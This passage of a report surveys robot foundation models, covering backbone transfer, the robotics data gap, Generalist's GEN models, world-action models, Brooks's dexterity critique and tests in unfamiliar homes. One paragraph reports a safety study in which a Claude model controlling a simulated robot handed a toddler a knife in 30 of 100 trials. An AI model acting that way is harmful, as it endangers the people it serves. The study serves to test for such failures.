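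Performance still depended heavily on learning from the web. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with random ones before robot training, the average number of tasks it completed on Calvin fell from 4.06 to 1.77, and its success rate on SimplerEnv fell from 47% to 18%. The robot data and the network's design were unchanged, so the difference is good evidence of transfer from web data to movement. A backbone has to know a good deal about images and language to be useful, but beyond that point, higher scores on general tests may add little.

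### Questions about robots are not practice at moving them

Robotics groups often try to improve a backbone by training it to answer questions about physical scenes, such as which object is closer or where the gripper should go next. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these datasets. One raised a model's score on questions about robot recordings by 60%, and another raised its score on pointing at the right place in an image by about 20%. But none of the seven extra kinds of training improved control on the Calvin benchmark, and most made it slightly worse. Algebra is less related to robot control than these skills are, so there is little reason to expect that skill at algebra would help much.

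The weak point was vision. Freezing the part of the backbone that processes images lowered the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SimplerEnv from 47% to 26%, while freezing the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each text token, made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this was because simulated scenes look unlike web photographs. They trained a backbone to predict robot movements from real photographs, then froze its vision component and trained it as a VLA. Its success rate rose from 28% to 46%, but stayed at 28% when they left the vision component out of the extra training. The model had therefore been missing visual information that is needed to move objects but not to describe them, such as a plug being two millimetres too far to the left of its socket. More realistic images alone would not have supplied it.

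### A much larger backbone

The models in that comparison were all small by current standards. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested backbones of up to 552 billion weights, freezing each one and training the same action component on top. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the six backbones. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects or surroundings of LIBERO tasks after training, and RoboCasa uses kitchens that differ from those in the training data.

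| Backbone | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7 | 23.3 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2 | 29.3 | 45.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7 | 31.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6 | 22.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1 | 45.1 | 54.9 |

Among backbones with up to 32 billion weights, larger ones did hardly any better in changed scenes, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings. The largest backbone, DeepSeek's model, was clearly better, but it also comes from a different family and received more than twice as many tokens for each observation, so its advantage may not come from size or general ability alone.

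The advantage was greatest when robot data was scarce. With five demonstrations per task in one part of LIBERO, the success rate was 39% for the smallest backbone tested and 77% for the largest. With 50 demonstrations, the largest backbone and one with 32 billion weights both reached 95%. Web knowledge seems to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs, and to matter less when demonstrations are plentiful.

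Frozen backbones worked much better for Yu and colleagues than for Driess and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. This is probably because Yu's team trained a large action component, with 32 layers, which could learn to extract details that a smaller one would miss. Many LIBERO tasks are also easier than folding a shirt.

Simulated scores like these depend heavily on the details of the test. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares π0.5 with another VLA on a part of LIBERO where both succeed about 98% of the time. When the objects started in other places, π0.5 still succeeded 89.5% of the time, but the other model succeeded only 22.1% of the time. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on a benchmark by learning where the objects usually are.

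Yu and colleagues also tested a real robot, which had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a power strip. With the largest backbone, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for a backbone with 2 billion weights. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur about 6% of the time. All the failures happened while the robot was inserting the plug. A third version used the backbone of π0.5, which is far smaller than DeepSeek's model but had already trained on a large amount of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, so the earlier robot training made up for nearly all the difference in size.

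## Robot models trained mainly on physical experience and video

In the test with the phone charger, earlier robot training nearly made up for a much smaller backbone. Developers may therefore gain more from collecting physical data than from waiting for smarter language models, and several companies are working on that assumption. Some record people's hands at work on an enormous scale, while others start from models that have learned to predict video. Both groups are short of data on physical movement.

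### The 100,000-year data gap

In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots, estimated the size of this shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a current vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time amounted to about one year.

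The calculation starts from an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, which Goldberg gives in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025). In another interview, A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), he says a large Qwen model's training data would take 1.2 billion hours to read, which is about 17 trillion words at that speed. Physical Intelligence had collected 10,000 hours of robot data, which Goldberg counts as one year of round-the-clock recording. At that rate, recording 1.2 billion hours would take 120,000 years.

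Goldberg doubts that the obvious remedies will close the gap soon. He told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that a person operating a robot by remote control for eight hours produces only eight hours of data. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software struggles to recover exact finger movements from flat images.

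He recommends using conventional engineering to get robots into paid work, where they can collect data. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years this way, though from a narrow range of tasks.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the robotics blog *It Can Think!*, is more optimistic. It estimates that one robot would need about 70,000 years to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount of text used to train the language model Llama 2. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. The post then divides by 10 for simulated data and by 10 again for video of people, which leaves 0.7 years. Dividing by 10 twice is too generous. If each robot-year comes with 10 years of simulation and 10 years of video, the total is 21 years of data, not 100, and the fleet would need 3.3 years. That is still far less than 100,000 years, if simulation and video are as useful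 as the post assumes.

Nobody knows how much data a capable robot needs. Goldberg's figure is the amount language models have used, and he suspects robots will need more. The most direct way to find out is to train on much more physical data and measure the results.

### Half a million hours of people at work

Generalist, a robotics company, released GEN-1 in April 2026 after training it on more than half a million hours of physical activity, or about 57 years of continuous recording. That is 50 times as much as Physical Intelligence's 10,000 hours. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists about 6,400 and 16,000 hours of data for two other robot models. The reading time in Goldberg's estimate is still 2,400 times as long as Generalist's dataset.

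All of the half million hours came from people rather than robots. They wore inexpensive recording devices while they carried out millions of activities, so Generalist could collect data without a robot for every worker. For its later model, GEN-1.5, Generalist describes recordings made with a pair of handheld grippers. A device like that can record the gripper's path directly, so its 3D movement doesn't have to be recovered from video.

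Generalist then trained GEN-1 on about one hour of robot data for each new task. From that data, the model had to learn both the task and how to control the robot's body. The table compares GEN-1's success rates with those of its predecessor, GEN-0, and a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
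| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% on these three jobs is good evidence that training on recordings of people doing other things transfers to robots, because Generalist describes the two models as versions of the same system, one with pretraining and one without.

The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to explain. GEN-1 had more data and computing power than GEN-0, but Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement. Generalist says GEN-1 is more accurately called a system than a model.

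GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for both GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 on identical boxes. However, the headline averages cover only three tasks, and Generalist acknowledges that some of the other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. The results show that half a million hours can be enough for excellent performance on some repetitive jobs, but not how the same robot would do on a job it had never practised.

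### Learning from one demonstration

GEN-1.5, which Generalist released in August 2026, needs much less practice. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. This is one-shot in-context learning, which language models have done since GPT-3. A language model that is given one question with its answer, then a second question, continues the pattern by answering the second.

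GEN-1.5 takes in the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings and outputs movements 100 times a second. To teach it a task, an operator puts a recording of sensor readings and gripper movements into that 30-second window. If a recording of somebody unzipping a pencil pouch takes up 10 seconds, the other 20 hold live readings from the robot's own sensors. The model then predicts the next movements, and the robot carries them out. The pouch may be in a different place than in the recording, so replaying the recorded movements would not work.

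Across ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration in its context window. When Generalist instead trained it for ten steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a task. *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026) points out that, unlike training, a demonstration in the context window produces no lasting skill, because the model's weights stay the same.

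Ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of "something it nearly knows". This resembles the finding that a little reinforcement learning can bring out skills a language model acquired in pretraining.

Generalist says it did not train the model to learn from demonstrations. The training data consisted of continuous recordings, with no sudden jumps from a demonstration to a robot's current view. The model may have gained this ability because physical work is repetitive. Somebody packing boxes makes nearly the same movements every few seconds, so a model that predicts the next movement has to learn to recognise a cycle and continue it. A demonstration may work because the model treats it as the previous cycle.

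### Demonstrations from simulators and human hands

Generalist recorded some demonstrations in a simulator instead of with a real gripper. A script or a person controlled a virtual robot, and a real robot then did the same task with objects of other sizes in other positions. The model's pretraining had included no simulated data. In some cases, the robot could also copy a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras. When Generalist put two recordings into the window, one of unzipping the pouch and one of taking out money, the robot did both in sequence and generated the movements in between.

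The experiments with tools used a version of the model that Generalist had trained on five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a banana instead of a brush, it swept with the banana. When it had a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, a strategy that did not appear in the demonstrations. In another test, a sheet of paper covered the bowl, and the robot removed the paper first.

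Generalist shows these abilities in videos but gives no success rates for them. A video shows that a robot scooped up a block with a dustpan at least once, but not that it would usually succeed. By contrast, the finding that GPT-6 Astra did worse on simulated tasks after one demonstration comes from hundreds of trials.

### How new were the tasks, and the method?

All the figures for GEN-1.5 come from Generalist, which calls the ten tasks diverse but doesn't say how it chose them or how many trials it ran. It also gives no success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration, which matters because a robot facing a closed jar might try to open it without being shown. If the success rate without a demonstration were 40%, the demonstration would account for only 19 of the 59 percentage points.

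The model may also have seen similar tasks in pretraining. Generalist says it did not engineer these tasks into the data, but that does not mean it removed similar ones. Its recordings come from homes, warehouses and factories, where people often open jars and zips. For the sweeping task, the company searched nearly 1.9 million scenes for the closest matches and found little resemblance. But it searched by text description, so it could have missed a similar scooping motion in a scene with an unrelated label. Ai and colleagues raised the same problem with π0.7.

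If the model had practised similar movements, it may have used the demonstration mainly to choose among them. That would still be valuable, because showing a robot how to seat one Lego brick on another is far easier than describing it in words. But choosing a practised movement would be nearer transfer than learning a new physical skill in ten seconds.

Generalist says its model is the first it knows of that can learn a wide range of dexterous tasks from one or a few demonstrations. The claim depends on the phrase "wide range", since one-shot learning by robots is older. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) describes several other systems. Instant Policy was trained in simulation and could pick up and place objects after a demonstration. The roboticist Edward Johns and his team taught a robot 1,000 tasks in a day with one demonstration each. Behavior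 Prompting Policy, like GEN-1.5, uses recordings from handheld grippers. Rhoda and Skild have published similar results, and Skild found that success rates rose predictably as it scaled up its training.

Paxton, a roboticist, considers this work a major advance. He writes that the ability usually does not arise naturally in robot models and that developers often have to train for it. Acquiring it from pretraining alone would be GEN-1.5's most unusual feature, but an outside team would need access to the model or its data to confirm that this happened.

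### Predicting video and movement together

Recording half a million hours of work is expensive, and a huge amount of ordinary video already exists. Video of a falling box doesn't include any robot commands, but a model trained to predict video can learn from it how boxes fall. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* calls a policy built on such a model a world-action model. A VLA is instead built on a model that answers questions about images.

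If the instruction is to tip a cereal box onto its side, the model predicts the next few moments of video, in which a gripper pushes the top of the box and the box topples. It also predicts the gripper movements that would make this happen. Web video can teach the model what toppling looks like, and robot recordings teach it which movements cause toppling. π0.7 also uses generated images, but they come from a separate model. 1X (2026), a home robot company, argues for starting with video because vision-language models learn more about what things are and what they mean than about how they move.

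*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach at NVIDIA with a model called DreamZero. On real robots, DreamZero generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as the best VLAs in the comparison. The comparison dates from February 2026, two months before π0.7.

*OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, started with a general video model and trained it further on more than 10,000 hours of robot video. It also changed the model so that each predicted frame depended only on earlier ones. The model's success rate rose from 68.4% to 97.8% on the part of the LIBERO benchmark with the longest tasks. Both changes were made together, so it is unclear how much each contributed, but the result suggests that general video alone was not enough.

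### Dream-1 on unfamiliar robots

Members of the DreamZero team founded Dream Labs after the surprising finding that, with only 30 minutes of data from a new robot, DreamZero could do tasks on it that were not in that data. In October 2026 the company released Dream-1, a world-action model that needs no data from the new robot. According to Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a customer can connect a robot with two arms and simple grippers to the company's servers and give it instructions immediately.

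Dream Labs shows the model running at 12 outside test sites, where robots folded a box in Seoul, stacked cubes in San Francisco and lifted a test tube from a rack in New York. It also controlled 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and a real PR2, a research robot that first appeared 18 years ago. These are selected clips, so they are better evidence of the range of robots and tasks than of reliability. In the company's own evaluation, Dream-1 averaged a score of 59% at about a sixteenth of Gemini 4 Argon's cost per attempt, according to *机器人行业"鸡生蛋"难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. This score isn't comparable with GEN-1.5's 59%, which came from different tests.

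Dream-1 is flexible partly because of its control interface. It outputs where each gripper should go and how far it should open. As with GPT-6 Astra, other software works out the joint angles, so two robots with very different arms can follow the same output. Dream-1's ability to interpret camera images and decide where the grippers should go carries over to the new robot, not its control of the joints.

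This design also causes some of the model's limitations. 吕 notes that because Dream-1 does not plan the path of the whole arm, it can fail when an obstacle is in the way, when a joint reaches its limit, or when a robot's arms are built very differently. It also does not cover walking, multi-fingered hands or whole-body control. For robots or tasks that it can't handle, Dream Labs offers to train a custom version on a few demonstrations from the customer, so fixing failed transfer still takes more data from the robot itself.

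### Rodney Brooks's objection

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argues that more recordings will not help if they leave out what matters most. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built humanoid robots since the early 1990s. He calls the idea that humanoids will match human manual skill within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

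Brooks accepts that learning from large datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but he argues that engineers first had to give the learning system the right input. Speech recognition, for example, built on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Software divided the sound into short frames and separated its frequencies before learning began.

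Brooks thinks companies trying to teach humanoids dexterity have chosen the wrong input. When he wrote, Figure planned to train its humanoids on first-person video of people, and Tesla had workers wear five cameras while they folded T-shirts. Neither method recorded what the hands felt. A person's fingers may be in almost the same position when holding an egg as when holding a golf ball, but the forces are different, and a camera captures little of that difference. Goldberg says each human hand has about 15,000 sensors. He agrees with Brooks that useful humanoids will take much longer than their promoters expect.

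Some of GEN-1's achievements are compatible with this view. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson noted that this is enough to fold towels and T-shirts, which require neither strong wrists nor a sense of touch. Packing a phone into a case and opening a zip are harder to reconcile with that estimate because they need more precision.

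But these successes do not show that vision is enough. GEN-1.5 receives readings from sensors other than cameras, and Generalist doesn't specify whether they include touch. People using handheld grippers can feel resistance and adjust their movements, so touch may have shaped the recorded movements even if the recordings contain no touch data. These robots also use simple grippers, while Brooks is concerned with hands that can do everything a person's can.

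Robotic surgery provides a better argument against Brooks. For many years, surgeons operated through simple robotic grippers that gave them no sense of touch, yet they could remove an appendix or sew up a wound. Goldberg thinks they judged the forces by watching the tissue deform, and takes this as evidence that complex manipulation may be possible with cameras alone. But the surgeons had a lifetime of experience with touch to help them interpret what they saw, which a model trained only on video lacks.

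Video models have trouble predicting how a robot's movements affect objects. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes WorldOracle, a benchmark that gives a model a real starting image and the movements a robot made, then compares the video it generates with what happened. In one case, a robot arm missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed the gripper lifting it. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but 45.4 for the object it was handling.

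O'Shei blames training data in which most grasps succeed, so a model learns that an object moves whenever a gripper closes near it. If he is right, recordings of failed grasps would help even without touch sensors. The test is also harder than ordinary robot control, because a working robot keeps getting new camera images and can see that its gripper is empty. Still, these models follow motion much better than contact, as one would expect from Brooks's argument.

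### Competition from general models

In late 2025, Goldberg used shoelaces as his example of a task that was still too difficult for robots. A year later, in tests by the robotics company XDOF, a robot tied a knot in a rope while controlled by GPT-6.2 Astra, which is not a specialised robot model (量子位, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). A knot in a rope is easier than a bow in a shoelace, but both require a robot to handle something that changes shape. XDOF ran each of 16 tasks 30 times with real two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after 143 failed attempts by others.

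General language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot policies, ahead of every model designed for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, but these results suggest that robots can improve without more data of their own.

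The case for physical data is stronger where speed and cost matter. GEN-1.5 can correct its movements many times in the minute or so that GPT-6 Astra needed for one step on a real arm, and Dream-1 is much cheaper to run than Gemini 4 Argon. General models may also have had some physical training, since OpenAI has robotics staff. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that one of them had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

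Language models' good behaviour in text also carries over poorly to robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, both as written questions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded safely in writing, but Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations when it controlled the robot. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real rates would be lower. They attribute many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings.

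The two approaches may also converge. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot developers to adopt the training method used for language models, starting with imitation on a huge scale and then using reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulators. The simulators would supply verifiable rewards, but these would be only as reliable as the simulated contact between the gripper and the object, and Goldberg says nobody can yet model that contact accurately.

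## Robots in unseen homes and in commercial use

Most of the robots described so far worked in simulators or in rooms their developers had set up. A robot in a customer's home must handle beds, drawers and towels it has never seen, and a business needs robots that work all day without an engineer nearby. Tests in unfamiliar homes and records of commercial use show how much of the skill seen in demonstrations carries over to those conditions.

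### Fourteen tasks and five levels of readiness

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed what autonomous robots can do. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator, which rules out most industrial robots in use today. They assigned each of 14 tasks one of five levels, based on the robot that did it best.

| Level | What robots have achieved | Tasks in February 2026 |
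|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects precisely, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
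| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Transporting a person inside a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

The two tasks at the lowest level require long sequences of varied steps. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positioned wooden planks while a person drove all the screws. Zippy, a robot that professional chefs use, can cook meat on a griddle, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. No robot had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on earlier ones.

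Some ratings depend heavily on how the task is defined. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. But Rivière and Denain's task was to plug in cables inside a cramped PC case, which no robot had attempted. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Rivière and Denain still rated laundry as validated only in the lab, because their definition also includes T-shirts, trousers and sweaters.

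Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main obstacle. Most demonstrations used a robot that its developers had fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and few tested it with new objects or in new places. Laundry and tidying were the main exceptions among the household tasks. Robots were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider this a smaller obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day or while its owner is out.

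### Why navigation came first

Navigation is also a physical task, and machines can already do it in real time in some uncontrolled surroundings. Underwater vehicles that inspect pipes are in commercial use, although the seabed can't be prepared for them. Thousands of self-driving trucks are also in commercial use in remote mines. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars, where it had to fly itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

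Rivière and Denain explain the difference mainly by how much error a task allows. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also avoids the contact forces that simulators model poorly, so realistic practice is easier to generate. Figure's *Project Go-Big* also suggests that navigation transfers easily. The company reports that its humanoids learned to navigate cluttered spaces using only first-person video of people.

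Robots already pick items in warehouses commercially, although the work involves a lot of contact. Amazon's Vulcan handles items as varied as books and bags of sweets, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses exceeds 99%. Vulcan works in a fixed position in an area without people, and it calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Contact alone therefore does not prevent commercial use either. Most of the tasks that robots still do only in the lab combine contact with surroundings that keep changing.

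This pattern fits the local-competence hypothesis, because a controlled warehouse keeps a robot close to the conditions it trained for. But it does not prove that manipulation is held back only by a lack of data, since navigation also tolerates more error. Driving, which has abundant data but little tolerance for error, improved much more slowly than software in METR's comparison. Deployed navigation is also weak evidence of transfer from general AI models, because most of it relies on purpose-built systems.

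### π0.5 in three new homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe an early test of whether a vision-language-action model could do chores in unfamiliar homes. Mobile robots in three real homes had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with 10 trials per task in each home. The tasks often took two to five minutes. Black and colleagues found that the robots succeeded consistently, but their scores gave partial credit. Putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%, so a high average does not mean that the robot usually finished the task.

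The model trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. Other sources, such as stationary robots and web images, supplied 97.6% of the examples in its first phase of training. Black and colleagues varied the number of homes and other locations in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104, while keeping the number of distinct data samples the same. Performance in mock homes generally improved with more locations. With 104, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes.

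Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* announcement (2025) shows which other data mattered. The table gives success rates for moving a requested object to the right place. The figures are best compared within each column, because the two columns involve different objects.

| Data left out of training | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web images and text | 82% | 74% |
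| Other robots in laboratories | 67% | 49% |
| Stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but added 20 percentage points with unfamiliar ones, probably by helping the model recognise them. Data from other robots mattered more in both cases. General language skill was also a poor substitute for robot experience in planning. When GPT-4, instead of π0.5, chose each step, the robot did worse than with any other planning method in the comparison. GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one might do much better.

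π0.5 still made mistakes that a person would not. Unfamiliar drawer handles defeated it, its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was meant to wipe, and it could open and close the same drawer several times while putting things away.

### The Robot Olympics

Roboticist Benjie Holson, whose estimate of robots' precision Brooks quoted, proposed the Robot Olympics, a set of everyday challenges with bronze, silver and gold levels in five categories. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at them in December 2025, using a model based on π0.6. The robots went through a self-closing door, used a key, washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and made a peanut butter sandwich. They completed the gold task in three categories and the silver task in the other two.

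Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the steps. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training. This model never completed a task, and its average progress was 9%. The difference is strong evidence that practice at some physical tasks helps with others.

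Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data, since people rarely write down physical skills that everybody has and nobody can fully explain. The ordinary vision-language model had web knowledge and a few hours of practice but lacked broader physical experience, and its failure supports this explanation.

The results also weaken Brooks's argument about touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. He had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors.

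The Robot Olympics did not test whether the robot's skills carried over to new places. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. A robot that can open one door after nine hours of recordings is useful only if someone is willing to make new recordings for each new door.

### Figure's robots in 30 rented homes

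Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that controls a humanoid's whole body, using three parts that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and the instructions. A faster network converts camera images, touch and joint positions into targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a third sends motor commands 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. Figure trained the balancing network in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human movement as a guide. Chat models have not shown this kind of real-time joint control.

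Figure's Helix 02 learned its tasks from data collected in the place where it would work, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. Its successor, Helix 2.5, had to work in places other than where its training data was collected. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote on 17 September 2026 that the company had rented 30 homes near San Francisco and was "doing tasks without any new training".

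*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, gives the rules and results of a test in which a humanoid robot did chores in 30 homes it had not seen before. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or make a bed with two pillows and a duvet. It had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. There was no partial credit. If a person had to intervene for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

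Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and the same training for each chore, but no pretraining on Index, the company's recordings of people at work.

| Chore | Without Index | With Index (Helix 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

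This is one of the clearest demonstrations of transfer in robotics, because only the pretraining differed. The transfer also depended little on skill with language or mathematics, because Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned only from Index before training on the chores. Helix 02, by contrast, had started from a vision-language model.

### What "no new training" covers

Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and did not adjust the model for any of them. The data for each chore also contained none of the test toys, towels or bedding; an AI model checked this first, and then people did. However, Figure had already trained Helix 2.5 on all three chores in other places and produced a separate version of the model for each chore. The test therefore measured near transfer, to new homes and objects within each chore.

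Index may also contain a lot of relevant practice. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports Figure's statement that no test chore made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. But Index was growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's recordings would be more than 900 hours.

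Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of data and the model's performance. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each twice the last. The error in predicting the robot's next movements fell with each doubling, and the first three results closely predicted the fourth. But the law does not show how much a lower prediction error improves the robot's success at tasks such as making beds, so it cannot yet be used to forecast when Helix will be reliable enough for customers.

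The homes were probably easier than many real ones. 极客公园's reporter thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. The three chores are also a small part of housework. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks.

### Poor generalisation or poor reliability?

Two of Figure's competitors criticised the results, according to 极客公园. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, argued that a 56% success rate proves that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of the home robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability.

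Zhao's distinction fits the evidence better. A robot that makes the bed 56% of the time, both in its training home and in every other home, has generalised perfectly but is still unreliable. Helix 2.5 seems close to this case. 爱范儿 reports that it matched the success rate Helix 02 had at a single familiar site, using half as much chore data. π0.5 did about as well in new homes as a version trained in them. Most of the remaining failures therefore probably come from the difficulty of the chores, not the unfamiliar rooms.

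### Sixty-one actions in a row

Helix 02's best-known demonstration is a four-minute video in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher without help. Figure counts 61 actions in it. As with Generalist's videos, one success is little evidence of how often the robot succeeds.

An owner cares more about the success rate. A robot with Helix 2.5's 67% success rate at making beds would fail more than twice a week if it tried to make one every morning. At 99%, it would fail three or four times a year.

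High success rates are hard to reach on long tasks because errors accumulate. If all 61 actions have to work and failures are independent, the calculation is:

`chance of finishing = (chance that one action works)^61`

If the robot gets each action right 99% of the time, it finishes the task 54% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 94% of the time.

A robot is more likely to complete a task if it can recover from failed actions. If each attempt at an action works only 90% of the time, a failure need not ruin the task as long as the robot notices it and can try again.

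| Attempts allowed per action | Chance that the action eventually works | Chance of finishing all 61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 99% | 54% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 94% |

Two extra attempts help as much here as making each action 100 times less likely to fail. Retrying after failures gave GPT-6 Astra its high success rate in the LIBERO-MAX tests. Helix 2.5 can also recover from failures. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot fails to grasp the last object in a room and then tries from another angle.

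Real robots gain less from retrying than the table suggests. A robot that misjudges where a cup is may make the same mistake on the next attempt, and it can retry only if it notices the failure and has time. Retrying also can't undo some errors. If one action in 1,000 breaks a glass, the chance of completing 61 actions without a breakage is 94%, however well the robot recovers from other errors.

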